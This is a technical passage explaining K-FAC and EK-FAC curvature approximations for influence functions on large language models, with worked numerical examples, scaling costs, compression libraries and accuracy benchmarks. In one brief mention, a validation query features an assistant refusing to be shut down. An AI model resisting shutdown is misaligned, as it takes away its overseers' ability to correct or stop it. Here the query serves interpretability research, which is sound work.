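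With these definitions, $\operatorname{vec}(ga^{\top})=a\otimes g$. For example, if $a=(2,3)$ and $g=(1,5)$, stacking the columns of $ga^{\top}$ gives $(2,10,3,15)$, which is 2 times $g$ followed by 3 times $g$. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is therefore

$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^{\top}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}\big].$$

Up to this point the algebra is exact. K-FAC then replaces the average of the Kronecker products with the Kronecker product of the averages:

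$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}].$$

K-FAC's approximation would be exact if a layer's inputs were statistically independent of its output gradients. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation and doubt that any realistic set of assumptions would make it exact. They showed that the error disappears if inputs and gradients jointly follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, though they knew of no reason to expect this. On a small digit classifier, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix. Hong and colleagues note that the approximation leaves K-FAC unable to represent an input pattern that produces both high activations and large gradients.

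K-FAC also sets the curvature between different layers to zero, so that each layer has a separate matrix to invert. Martens and Grosse found that this approximates the full matrix poorly but its inverse reasonably well, and the calculation uses the inverse. They explain that an entry of the inverse reflects how much one derivative helps to predict another when all the rest are known, and the most helpful derivatives are usually in the same layer. They also built a more accurate version that keeps the links between adjacent layers, but influence functions use the simpler one.

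Hong and colleagues cite a proof that these links between blocks of parameters become relatively weaker as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have one class for each token in their vocabulary. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training.

Two identities make the factored matrix easy to use. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. And multiplying a Kronecker product by a stacked matrix $V$ reduces to ordinary matrix multiplication: $(A\otimes S)\operatorname{vec}(V)=\operatorname{vec}(SVA^{\top})$. If $V$ holds the layer's part of a query gradient, in the same shape as the weights, then

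$$G_\ell^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(V)\approx\operatorname{vec}\big(S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}\big).$$

No step of this calculation constructs the large matrix.

### The cost of one inversion

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. Its full curvature block has about 67 million rows and columns. K-FAC needs only a matrix $A$ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a matrix $S$ of 16,384 by 16,384.

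| | Full block | K-FAC's two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 4.5 quadrillion | 285 million |
| Storage at four bytes per entry | 18 petabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| Rough number of multiplications to invert | $3\times10^{23}$ | $4.5\times10^{12}$ |
| Multiplications to apply the inverse to one vector | $4.5\times10^{15}$ | $1.4\times10^{12}$ |

Computing the two small inverses takes 4.5 trillion multiplications, about as many as the layer uses for a forward and backward pass over 22,000 tokens. But the inverses take longer to compute than those passes, because inverting a matrix takes several times as long as multiplying matrices of the same size and is harder to run in parallel.

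During training, the inverse has to be recomputed because the parameters change at every step, and the curvature changes with them. Martens and Grosse recomputed it only every 20 steps and accepted slightly worse updates in between. Even then, a training run of 100,000 steps would need 5,000 inversions for each layer.

Influence functions use a model with fixed parameters, so each layer needs only one inversion, which every later query can reuse. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe the computation needed for inversion as substantial in training but inconsequential for influence functions. Each new query takes two matrix multiplications per layer. For the layer in the table, that is about as much computation as a forward and backward pass over 7,000 tokens. LiSSA, by contrast, needs a new run for each query.

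### Measuring the curvature afresh

EK-FAC corrects part of the error that comes from treating inputs and output gradients as independent. It uses the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a curvature matrix, the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Write

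$$A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^{\top},\qquad S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^{\top},$$

where the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are eigenvectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, and the diagonal matrices $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_S$ hold the eigenvalues. The K-FAC matrix then has the decomposition

$$A\otimes S=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)(\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S)(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^{\top}.$$

Each of its eigenvectors combines one direction $r_j$ from the input side (a column of $Q_A$) with one direction $q_i$ from the output side (a column of $Q_S$). K-FAC takes the curvature along this combination to be the product of the two eigenvalues:

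$$\lambda_{ij}^{\text{K-FAC}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i^{\top}g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r_j^{\top}a)^2\big].$$

George and colleagues keep the eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared size of the pseudo-gradient in that direction:

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i^{\top}\,\mathcal{D}W\,r_j)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i^{\top}g)^2\,(r_j^{\top}a)^2\big].$$

The only difference is that the average now covers the product, so any link between large inputs and large gradients is included. (The second form holds for a single outer product. For a text sequence, where $\mathcal{D}W$ is a sum over tokens, the first form applies.)

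In the layer with 67 million weights, K-FAC derives all 67 million curvature values from 20,480 eigenvalues. EK-FAC measures each value separately, which is feasible because there are only as many values as weights. Including the two eigenvector matrices, EK-FAC stores about 352 million numbers for this layer, 5.25 times the number of weights.

George and colleagues proved that, for the given eigenvectors, the measured curvature values minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of the approximation and those of the true block. Rotating both matrices into the coordinates of the eigenvectors leaves this sum unchanged. In those coordinates the approximation is diagonal, so it can match only the diagonal entries of the true block, and the measured values match them exactly. Because K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors, EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by this measure.

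EK-FAC's correction was originally meant to speed up training. Finding eigenvectors is slow, but remeasuring the values along them is fast enough to do on every batch, so EK-FAC can update the eigenvectors rarely and still follow changes in curvature. On a network that compresses and reconstructs digit images, EK-FAC lowered the training loss faster per pass over the data than K-FAC. In computing time, it only matched K-FAC unless it used a running average of the measured values. For one image classifier, K-FAC with smaller batches also caught up in computing time. These experiments used the empirical Fisher and tested training speed, so they give little direct evidence about the accuracy of influence estimates.

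### A small worked example

A layer with two inputs and one output illustrates the difference between the two methods. Suppose the input is $(1,0)$ with probability 3/4 and $(0,1)$ with probability 1/4. The output gradient is $\pm 1$ for the first input and $\pm 3$ for the second, with either sign equally likely.

The pseudo-gradient for the two weights is $(\pm1,0)$ in the common case and $(0,\pm3)$ in the rare one. The true curvature is $\tfrac34\times1^2=0.75$ for the first weight and $\tfrac14\times3^2=2.25$ for the second, with no interaction between them.

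K-FAC averages the inputs and the output gradients separately. The input matrix $A$ has 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The average squared output gradient is $S=\tfrac34\times1+\tfrac14\times9=3$. Their product gives curvatures of 2.25 and 0.75, but the true values are 0.75 and 2.25. Because K-FAC applies the same average squared gradient to both inputs, the more common input appears to have the higher curvature.

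The eigenvectors of $A$ are the two coordinate axes. EK-FAC measures the average squared pseudo-gradient along each axis and recovers 0.75 and 2.25. Applying each inverse to the vector $(1,1)$ divides its entries by the two curvatures:

| | Curvature of the two weights | Inverse applied to $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True block | 0.75, 2.25 | 1.33, 0.44 |
| K-FAC | 2.25, 0.75 | 0.44, 1.33 |
| EK-FAC | 0.75, 2.25 | 1.33, 0.44 |

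For a query with gradient $(1,1)$, a common training example with gradient $(1,0)$ and a rare one with gradient $(0,3)$ have scores of equal size, 1.33, under the true curvature. Under K-FAC, the scores are 0.44 and 4, so the rare example appears nine times as influential as the common one.

### Directions that EK-FAC does not correct

EK-FAC recovers the true inverse in this example only because K-FAC's eigenvectors were already right. Hong and colleagues point out that the correction rescales the curvature along these directions but cannot rotate them. Suppose instead that the input is $(2,1)$ half the time, with an output gradient of $\pm1$, and $(2,-1)$ the other half, with an output gradient of $\pm3$. The true block is

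$$G_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}20&-8\\-8&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average $A$ is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, because the off-diagonal entries from the two kinds of input cancel. Its eigenvectors are again the coordinate axes. K-FAC and EK-FAC both give curvatures of 20 and 5 but leave out the interaction of $-8$. The true inverse maps $(1,1)$ to $(0.36,0.78)$, while the inverse of either approximation maps it to $(0.05,0.20)$.

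George and colleagues caution, alongside their proof, that a closer match to the matrix does not guarantee a closer match after inverting it and applying it to a vector. In the same example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2.77 and 1.29 is much further from the true block than EK-FAC's matrix is, yet its inverse maps $(1,1)$ to almost exactly the right answer. The proof therefore does not establish how accurate the resulting influence scores are, so their accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

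### Adding the damping

Influence functions need the inverse of $G+\lambda I$, not of $G$. With plain K-FAC this causes a difficulty, because $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is no longer a single Kronecker product, and two small inverses are not enough. Martens and Grosse usually avoided the problem by dividing the damping between the two factors:

$$\big(A+\pi\sqrt{\lambda}\,I\big)\otimes\Big(S+\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi}\,I\Big).$$

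The number $\pi$ (not the circle constant) balances the two parts according to the average eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. Multiplying out the brackets gives the desired $\lambda I$ plus two unwanted terms, which can be large. In the first worked example, with $\lambda=0.15$, this formula raises K-FAC's curvatures from 2.25 and 0.75 to about 3.59 and 1.61, while exact damping would raise them only to 2.40 and 0.90. Martens and Grosse found that the factored version often trained networks better than exact damping, though they could not fully explain why. That result does not justify using it in influence functions, which are meant to estimate a quantity defined by the exact sum $G+\lambda I$.

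EK-FAC handles damping without any further approximation. Adding $\lambda I$ leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and raises every curvature value by $\lambda$. The damped product is

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(V)\approx\operatorname{vec}\Big(Q_S\Big[\big(Q_S^{\top}VQ_A\big)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda)\Big]Q_A^{\top}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the table of measured values, with the same shape as $W$, and $\oslash$ means dividing entry by entry. The formula rotates the query gradient into the coordinates of the eigenvectors, divides each entry by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back.

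Grosse and colleagues set each layer's $\lambda$ to one tenth of that layer's average measured curvature. In the first worked example the average is 1.5, so $\lambda$ is 0.15, and the product of the inverse curvature with $(1,1)$ changes from $(1.33,0.44)$ to $(1.11,0.42)$. Their estimates therefore correspond to a PBRF with a different penalty on parameter changes in each layer, instead of one for the whole network.

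### Fitting and using the approximation

For a trained model, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Run training text through the model, sample labels from its predictions, and backpropagate. For each layer, average $aa^{\top}$ to get $A$ and $gg^{\top}$ to get $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$.
3. Compute pseudo-gradients again, rotate them into the coordinates of the eigenvectors, and average their squares to get $\Lambda$.
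4. For each query, compute its gradient and apply the damped inverse layer by layer.
5. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate training sequence, and add up the layers.

Only the last two steps depend on the query. The fitting also needs only a sample of text, because it estimates averages.

Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that bugs in KFAC code are easy to introduce and hard to detect. One cause is that there are two ways to flatten a weight matrix. Papers usually stack its columns, as this report does, while software usually joins its rows, which reverses the order of the factors to $S\otimes A$. If a layer has as many inputs as outputs, a program that mixes the two conventions will still run but give wrong results.

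The formulas that Grosse and colleagues printed also use transposes inconsistently. The decomposition stores eigenvectors as columns, but the measurement of $\Lambda$ and the final matrix formula are correct only if the eigenvectors are rows. Copying these formulas directly into code would rotate the gradients the wrong way.

Dangel and colleagues also describe the risk of scaling errors, which can arise because software often divides the loss by the number of examples or labels. If the curvature omits this factor, a fixed $\lambda$ will damp the matrix more or less than intended. A $\lambda$ proportional to the average curvature changes by the same factor, so an error shared by all layers doesn't change the ranking of training examples.

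Some programs record each layer's inputs and gradients by attaching to standard linear-layer objects. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that the default attention code in the machine-learning library PyTorch does not use these objects. To include attention layers, users have to rewrite that code first.

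## How was the method scaled to 52 billion parameters?

With EK-FAC, the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) for a new query takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer. To use EK-FAC on a 52-billion-parameter language model, Grosse and colleagues had to adapt it to gradients that sum over hundreds of tokens, fit its matrices into memory, and reduce the compute needed for the gradients of millions of training sequences.

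### From query to ranked list

Grosse and colleagues studied four transformer language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were pretrained research models that had not been fine-tuned into assistants, but many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant based on a larger model. The scores therefore indicate which texts made an answer available to a pretrained model, not why the finished assistant chose that answer over another. Because the patterns of influence changed with model size, the researchers were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant's larger model.

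The 52-billion-parameter experiments used the five-step procedure from the previous section, with damping set to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. The candidates were 512-token sequences of pretraining text. For each query, the candidates were ranked by influence score, and the highest-scoring ones were examined.

The influence calculation included only the weights of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. These layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. The calculation treated the attention weights, embeddings and other parameters as fixed, so it probably misses some patterns of influence.

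### Gradients that sum over tokens

K-FAC was derived for layers whose gradient is a single outer product, $ga^{\top}$. An MLP layer in a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so its gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is a sum:

$$\mathcal{D}W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

The curvature is the average square of this sum, which depends on how the tokens' contributions are correlated. Suppose each of 512 tokens contributes $+1$ or $-1$ in some direction with equal probability. If the signs are independent, most contributions cancel and the average square is 512. If all the contributions in a sequence have the same sign, the average square is $512^2$, or 262,144.

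Grosse and colleagues expected the contributions of a document's tokens to agree more in some directions than in others. Contributions related to grammar might be largely independent from one token to the next, while those related to the document's topic would tend to agree throughout. If so, fitting K-FAC to single tokens and multiplying the result by a constant would not account for the difference between directions.

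The versions of K-FAC for image-recognition and recurrent networks handle such sums with extra statistical assumptions, which may not hold for transformers. Grosse and colleagues instead fitted the two factors $A$ and $S$ as if all tokens were independent and computed their eigenvectors. They then measured the curvature along each eigenvector using the exact pseudo-gradients, summed over the whole sequence. The measured curvature values therefore include the correlations between tokens, although the eigenvectors do not. (The loss must also be a sum over tokens, not the mean that training code often uses, for the Fisher matrix to equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian.)

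EK-FAC still leaves out interactions between the eigenvectors, and correlated tokens can create them. Suppose that a sequence's pseudo-gradient along two of them is $(4,1)$ or $(-4,-1)$, with equal probability. The true block and EK-FAC's version of it are

$$\begin{pmatrix}16&4\\4&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean curvature is 8.5, so the damping is 0.85. If a query and a training sequence both have the gradient $(4,1)$, the size of the influence score should be 0.95, but EK-FAC gives 1.49. If both have the gradient $(1,-4)$, a direction in which the true curvature is zero, the size should be 20, but EK-FAC gives 8.7. The errors are large in this example because the two contributions always rise and fall together. The errors would be small if the eigenvectors matched the patterns of correlation between tokens.

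### Fitting the matrices into memory

EK-FAC's eigenvectors and curvature values take up extra memory. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the overhead relative to its $MP$ weights is

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

This overhead is 3 for a square layer and grows as the two sides become less equal. MLP layers typically widen each token's vector fourfold and then narrow it again, which gives an overhead of 5.25, as in the earlier example of a 4,096 by 16,384 layer. If these layers hold two thirds of a 52-billion-parameter model's weights, as in a standard transformer, EK-FAC has to store about 180 billion numbers for them, 3.5 times the model's total parameter count.

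For the 52-billion-parameter model only, Grosse and colleagues split each layer's inputs and outputs in half and ignored correlations between the halves. This turns $A$ and $S$ into two smaller blocks each and halves the memory they need. For the example layer, the total overhead falls from 5.25 to about 3.1. They compared the split and full versions only on the 810-million-parameter model, where the split slightly changed the scores for five queries.

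### Searching the training text

In most of Grosse and colleagues' experiments, calculating the gradients of the candidate sequences still took more compute than any other step. They tried to reduce this by filtering the candidates before calculating gradients and by sharing each gradient among many queries.

The filter used TF-IDF, a standard text-search score based on shared words, on the assumption that relevant text has at least some words in common with the query. In their variant of the BM25 formula, a token that occurs in $n$ of the corpus's $C$ documents has the weight

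$$\log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right).$$

In a corpus of 10 million sequences, a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and a token found in only 1,000 has a weight of 9.2. A sequence's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. The method computes gradients only for the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query.

The filter biases the results because it excludes texts that express the same idea in different words before their influence is calculated. This would hide some of the abstract connections the researchers most wanted to find. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries may have different influential sequences only because the filter selected different candidates.

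Query batching avoids this bias by scanning unfiltered text. The gradient of a training sequence does not depend on the query, so one scan can serve many queries if all their IHVPs fit in memory. Each IHVP has as many entries as the MLP layers have weights, so only a handful fit at full size. Saving them to disk does not help, because loading a gradient takes longer than computing it.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the inverse-Hessian-vector products (IHVPs) so that hundreds of queries could share one scan of the training data. In each layer, the gradient of a 20-token query is a sum of 20 outer products, so it has a rank of at most 20 and can be described completely by 20 pairs of vectors. Multiplying by EK-FAC's inverse removes this low-rank structure, because it divides the rotated gradient entry by entry. But they found that 32 pairs of vectors still gave almost the same scores on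 the 52-billion-parameter model. For a layer of 4,096 by 16,384, this reduces 67 million numbers to about 655,000, roughly 100 times fewer.

To decide how much text to scan, "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimated how many random sequences it would take to find ten that scored at least as high as the filter's ten best. Most queries needed about 5 million. The remaining experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. This is only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

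Scanning 10 million sequences with the largest model takes roughly $1.6\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, assuming about six per parameter per token, as in training. One Nvidia A100 chip would need nearly 3,000 hours at half its peak speed. Sharing the scan among 100 queries reduces this to about 30 hours per query, compared with about 3 hours for the 10,000 candidates of the TF-IDF filter. Query batching therefore removes the filter's bias but takes about ten times as much compute per query, which is still manageable.

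### Splitting a score by layer and token

K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore the curvature between layers, which makes the influence score a sum of separate contributions from each layer. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the score splits further:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\nabla_{\ell}f^{\top}\big(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I\big)^{-1}r_{\ell,t}.$$

Here $\nabla_\ell f$ is the query gradient for layer $\ell$, $\hat G_\ell$ is EK-FAC's approximation of the layer's curvature, and $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training gradient that comes from token $t$.

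In the 52-billion-parameter model, the layers contributed almost equally on average across the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries, but individual queries differed. For simple facts and memorized quotations, most of the influence came from the upper layers, while for mathematics, code and translation it came mainly from the middle layers. The 810-million-parameter model had roughly similar but less consistent patterns.

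Grosse and colleagues also recalculated some influence scores using a third of the layers at a time. One query completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential training sequence contained the name of the index when they used the upper or lower third, but with the middle third it was a general list of economic indicators that did not mention the index. Earlier researchers had often saved time by computing influence for the last layer only, which would miss sequences like this list.

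Token scores are harder to interpret because they measure the update at a token's position, not the effect of the token itself. The layer's input at that position carries information from earlier tokens, and the output gradient carries information from later ones. If attention gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may have a high score even though deleting it would change little. Each position also predicts the next token, so in the phrase "President George Washington" the influence of learning to predict "George" is attributed to "President".

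For the same reason, a negative token score does not mean the sequence would have more influence without that token. Grosse and colleagues learned little from the signs and used the scores mainly to see which part of a sequence mattered.

They also tried measuring the effect of erasing a token, either as a prediction target, by dropping its term from the loss, or as an input, by replacing its vector with zeros. Neither requires a separate run for each token. For targets, one moves the parameters slightly in the direction of the query's IHVP and compares every token's log-probability before and after, which takes two forward passes. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple method highlighted the word "of" in the most influential sequence, while erasing inputs highlighted "water" and erasing targets highlighted "hydrogen".

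Some high-ranking sequences got nearly all their influence from one or two tokens and often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues also used the token scores to identify these sequences. They marked a sequence as spurious if the square root of the sum of its squared token scores was more than two thirds of the sum of their absolute values. The ratio of the two is 0.04 when 512 tokens contribute equally, 0.58 for three equal tokens and 0.71 for two, so the rule affects only extreme cases. Grosse and colleagues normally left the marked sequences out of their examples, although they could not tell whether the scores were errors or real influences.

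### Storing compressed gradients

The 2023 pipeline had to scan the training text again for each new batch of queries because full training gradients are too large to store. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) compressed the gradients so that they could compute them once and keep them on disk.

Their method, LoGra, uses the outer-product structure of the gradient. In each layer, it multiplies the inputs $a_t$ and the output gradients $g_t$ by small fixed matrices $P_a$ and $P_g$, and combines the shortened vectors:

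$$\sum_t (P_g\,g_t)(P_a\,a_t)^{\top}.$$

LoGra never has to construct the full gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model with gradients compressed to about 4,000 dimensions, LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, while a single matrix that compressed the full gradient would take up 128 terabytes. The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients is also small enough to compute without a Kronecker approximation.

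Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. EK-FAC processed 12.2 query-training pairs per second, so 256 queries would take 11,300 hours. LoGra processed 79,004 pairs per second, almost 6,500 times as many, once the compressed gradients were on disk.

The gain for the whole job is much smaller, because that figure leaves out the time to compute the gradients. At the measured speed of 4,696 tokens per second, computing and storing them takes about 59 hours, and scoring takes another two. The total is about 185 times less than EK-FAC's 11,300 hours. The EK-FAC baseline handled only four queries at a time, so it went through the data 64 times. If all 256 queries had shared one pass, as rank-32 compression allows, it would have taken roughly 180 hours. LoGra's main advantage over query batching is that later queries do not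 need another pass through the data.

The compression discards information, however. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that low-dimensional projections would work well, because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important. Choe and colleagues argue that damping already suppresses low-curvature directions, so dropping many of them should do limited harm. This argument supports a projection that keeps the high-curvature directions, but the one they tried did relatively poorly on GPT-2, and they used random projections for the larger models. In retraining tests on three small networks, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

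It also needs 3.5 terabytes of disk space for the billion tokens, compared with 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC's matrices. At the same rate, Llama 3's full training corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 50 petabytes of storage and nearly 900,000 hours on an A100.

Later methods reduce the storage further. *LoRIF* (2026) replaces each compressed gradient matrix with a few pairs of vectors. It reports faster queries and up to 20 times less storage than LoGra, on models of up to 70 billion parameters and up to 3.8 million training examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the loss of safe behaviour back to training data, uses a single pair of vectors per layer, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

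Other researchers simplify the curvature calculation. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) drops the larger of K-FAC's two factors. For a layer of 4,096 by 16,384, this reduces the computation needed for inversion by a factor of about 65, but it ignores differences in curvature on the wider side of the layer. *Concept Influence* (2026) leaves out whole layers. In almost all its tests, scores computed from only every fifth or sixth layer had a correlation above 0.9 with the original scores. On medical and mathematical data, the correlation was only 0.6 to 0.7, so the shortcut is not reliable for every kind of query.

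### Software libraries and current costs

Kronfluence is an open-source library for K-FAC and EK-FAC influence functions. According to its project page, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, it supports linear and convolutional layers and has not yet had a stable release. It fits the curvature in a separate step from scoring, so fitting is worthwhile only when there are many scores to compute. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes this point and reports that the fitted matrices for a 2.8-billion-parameter model took up 41 gigabytes on disk.

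Scoring is slow on older hardware. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), Kronfluence took about 16 hours per query to score 100,000 documents of up to 300 tokens, using a model with about a billion parameters on one V100, a 2017 GPU. At that rate, scoring 10 million documents would take more than two months per query.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that can either store gradients or score them immediately. Stored gradients can be reused for new queries without another pass over the data, but they must be compressed when the training set is large. Immediate scoring needs little disk space and no compression, but the user has to choose the queries in advance. On a machine with eight A100s, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC on models of up to 14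 billion parameters with either Bergson or Kronfluence. Without any curvature matrix, Bergson could handle a model with 72 billion parameters. Neither library tracks the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

The newest of these libraries, dattri-LLM, gets part of its speed without approximation. It either keeps a layer's gradient as the separate vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$ or multiplies them out into a matrix, whichever takes less computation. For 512 tokens and a layer of 4,096 by 16,384, the separate vectors contain about 10 million numbers and the matrix contains 67 million. Multiplying them out becomes worthwhile for longer sequences or when comparing many queries with many training examples.

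Liu and colleagues compared four libraries on models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using four H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. LogIX is the library that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra. The table gives the number of 512-token training sequences processed per second with EK-FAC. A dash means the run did not fit in memory.

| Library | Curvature matrices | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 110B |
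|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Compressed | 337 | 116 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | Compressed | 49.9 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Bergson | Full size | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Kronfluence | Full size | 8.3 | 1.0 | – | – | – |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from compression. Each run also covered only 512 sequences and included the time to fit the curvature. This puts full-size matrices at a disadvantage, because their long fixed setup time would matter less in a long scan. In a separate test on a 410-million-parameter model, with full-size matrices in every library, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds, Bergson 278 and Kronfluence 347.

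At 5.6 sequences per second, scanning 10 million sequences with the 110-billion-parameter model would take about three weeks on the four H200s. This scan would cover as many sequences as the one in 2023, with a model twice the size, and many research groups could run it. But it would use compressed gradients for every layer and cover only 5 billion tokens.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much compression reduced accuracy. They trained three models briefly on 512 sequences, repeated the training with single sequences removed, and compared the changes in loss with the influence scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, compression cut the computing time for 64 queries from 3,444 seconds to 126, but the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes fell from 0.40 to 0.30. For models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, compression changed the correlation by less than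 0.04.

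## How accurate is the curvature approximation?

EK-FAC ignores the curvature between layers, and within each layer it can only represent curvature along Kronecker-product directions. Its influence scores therefore differ from those given by the damped Gauss-Newton formula. This matters in practice only if a more exact calculation would better predict the effect of changing the training data.

### Agreement with the PBRF

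Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, the quantity the formula approximates. They trained a small network and used EK-FAC, LiSSA, and plain dot products between gradients to estimate the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss of a random test example. Using plain dot products is equivalent to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity. They then optimized the PBRF objective directly and computed the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the results. They reported the average correlation over 10 test examples.

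The small experiments covered two regression datasets from the UCI repository (on concrete and building energy use) and three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20, and the others had two hidden layers. On every dataset, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the dot products did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when computing several measurements, even counting the time to fit its matrices.

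Matching LiSSA is a weaker result than matching the exact inverse, because LiSSA approaches the exact answer only if it runs for enough steps. Grosse's team ran it for as many steps as the dataset had examples. For the Concrete dataset, that was fewer than a thousand, which may be too few for LiSSA to converge in directions of low curvature.

The same test on the 810-million-parameter language model used five queries, including the one about inflation and the one in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. The PBRF is hard to compute at this size. The researchers approximated it with many optimization steps and were not confident of solving it to high accuracy. EK-FAC and LiSSA again performed similarly, and both did better than dot products.

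The top-ranked texts also differed. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's most influential sequence was a talk about the 300 Spartans, who went into battle knowing they would not come back. The dot product's top sequence came from a description of a craft project with pockets and envelopes. In general, EK-FAC's top sequences for this model shared words with the query, while those from dot products had no noticeable relationship to it.

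Grosse and colleagues did not validate the models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters in this way. The largest one also relied on the split matrices described earlier. The validation used random training examples, whereas the later searches were for the highest-ranked of 10 million sequences. A random sample of 500 has only about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of the top 100. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about accuracy at the top of the ranking.

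### The linear datamodeling score

Testing whether a more accurate calculation improves attribution requires a benchmark that doesn't depend on the influence function formula. Researchers usually use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is based on retraining.

The procedure starts by drawing $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often 100 subsets with half the data in each. For each subset, one trains the model several times with different random seeds $\xi$ and averages the query measurement $f$ over the runs. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores $\tau(z)$ of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

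$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,f(\theta^s(S_j;\xi))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Here $\theta^s(S_j;\xi)$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$ with seed $\xi$. The final figure is an average over many queries.

For example, suppose four training examples have scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The scores add up to a predicted total of 5 for the subset containing the first and second examples, 2 for the first and fourth, and −1 for the third and fourth. If retraining on these subsets gives the query log-probabilities of −1.0, −1.4 and −1.2 respectively, the predictions rank the best subset correctly but reverse the other two, so the LDS is 0.5.

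A method can agree closely with the PBRF and still have a low LDS. The PBRF describes a small adjustment to one trained model, while the LDS measures how well a method predicts the behavior of new models trained from scratch without half of the data. The LDS is therefore affected by the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps that Bae and colleagues identified, as well as by errors in the curvature approximation. But if only the curvature approximation changes, any change in the LDS is due to that approximation.

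The LDS uses large groups because the effect of removing a single example is small compared with the randomness of training. It therefore tests sums of thousands of scores, and one greatly exaggerated score can distort the prediction for every subset that contains that example. It does not directly test whether the few highest-ranked examples are the right ones. It also requires training many models, which would take far too much compute for large language model pretraining. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models.

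### Where the error comes from

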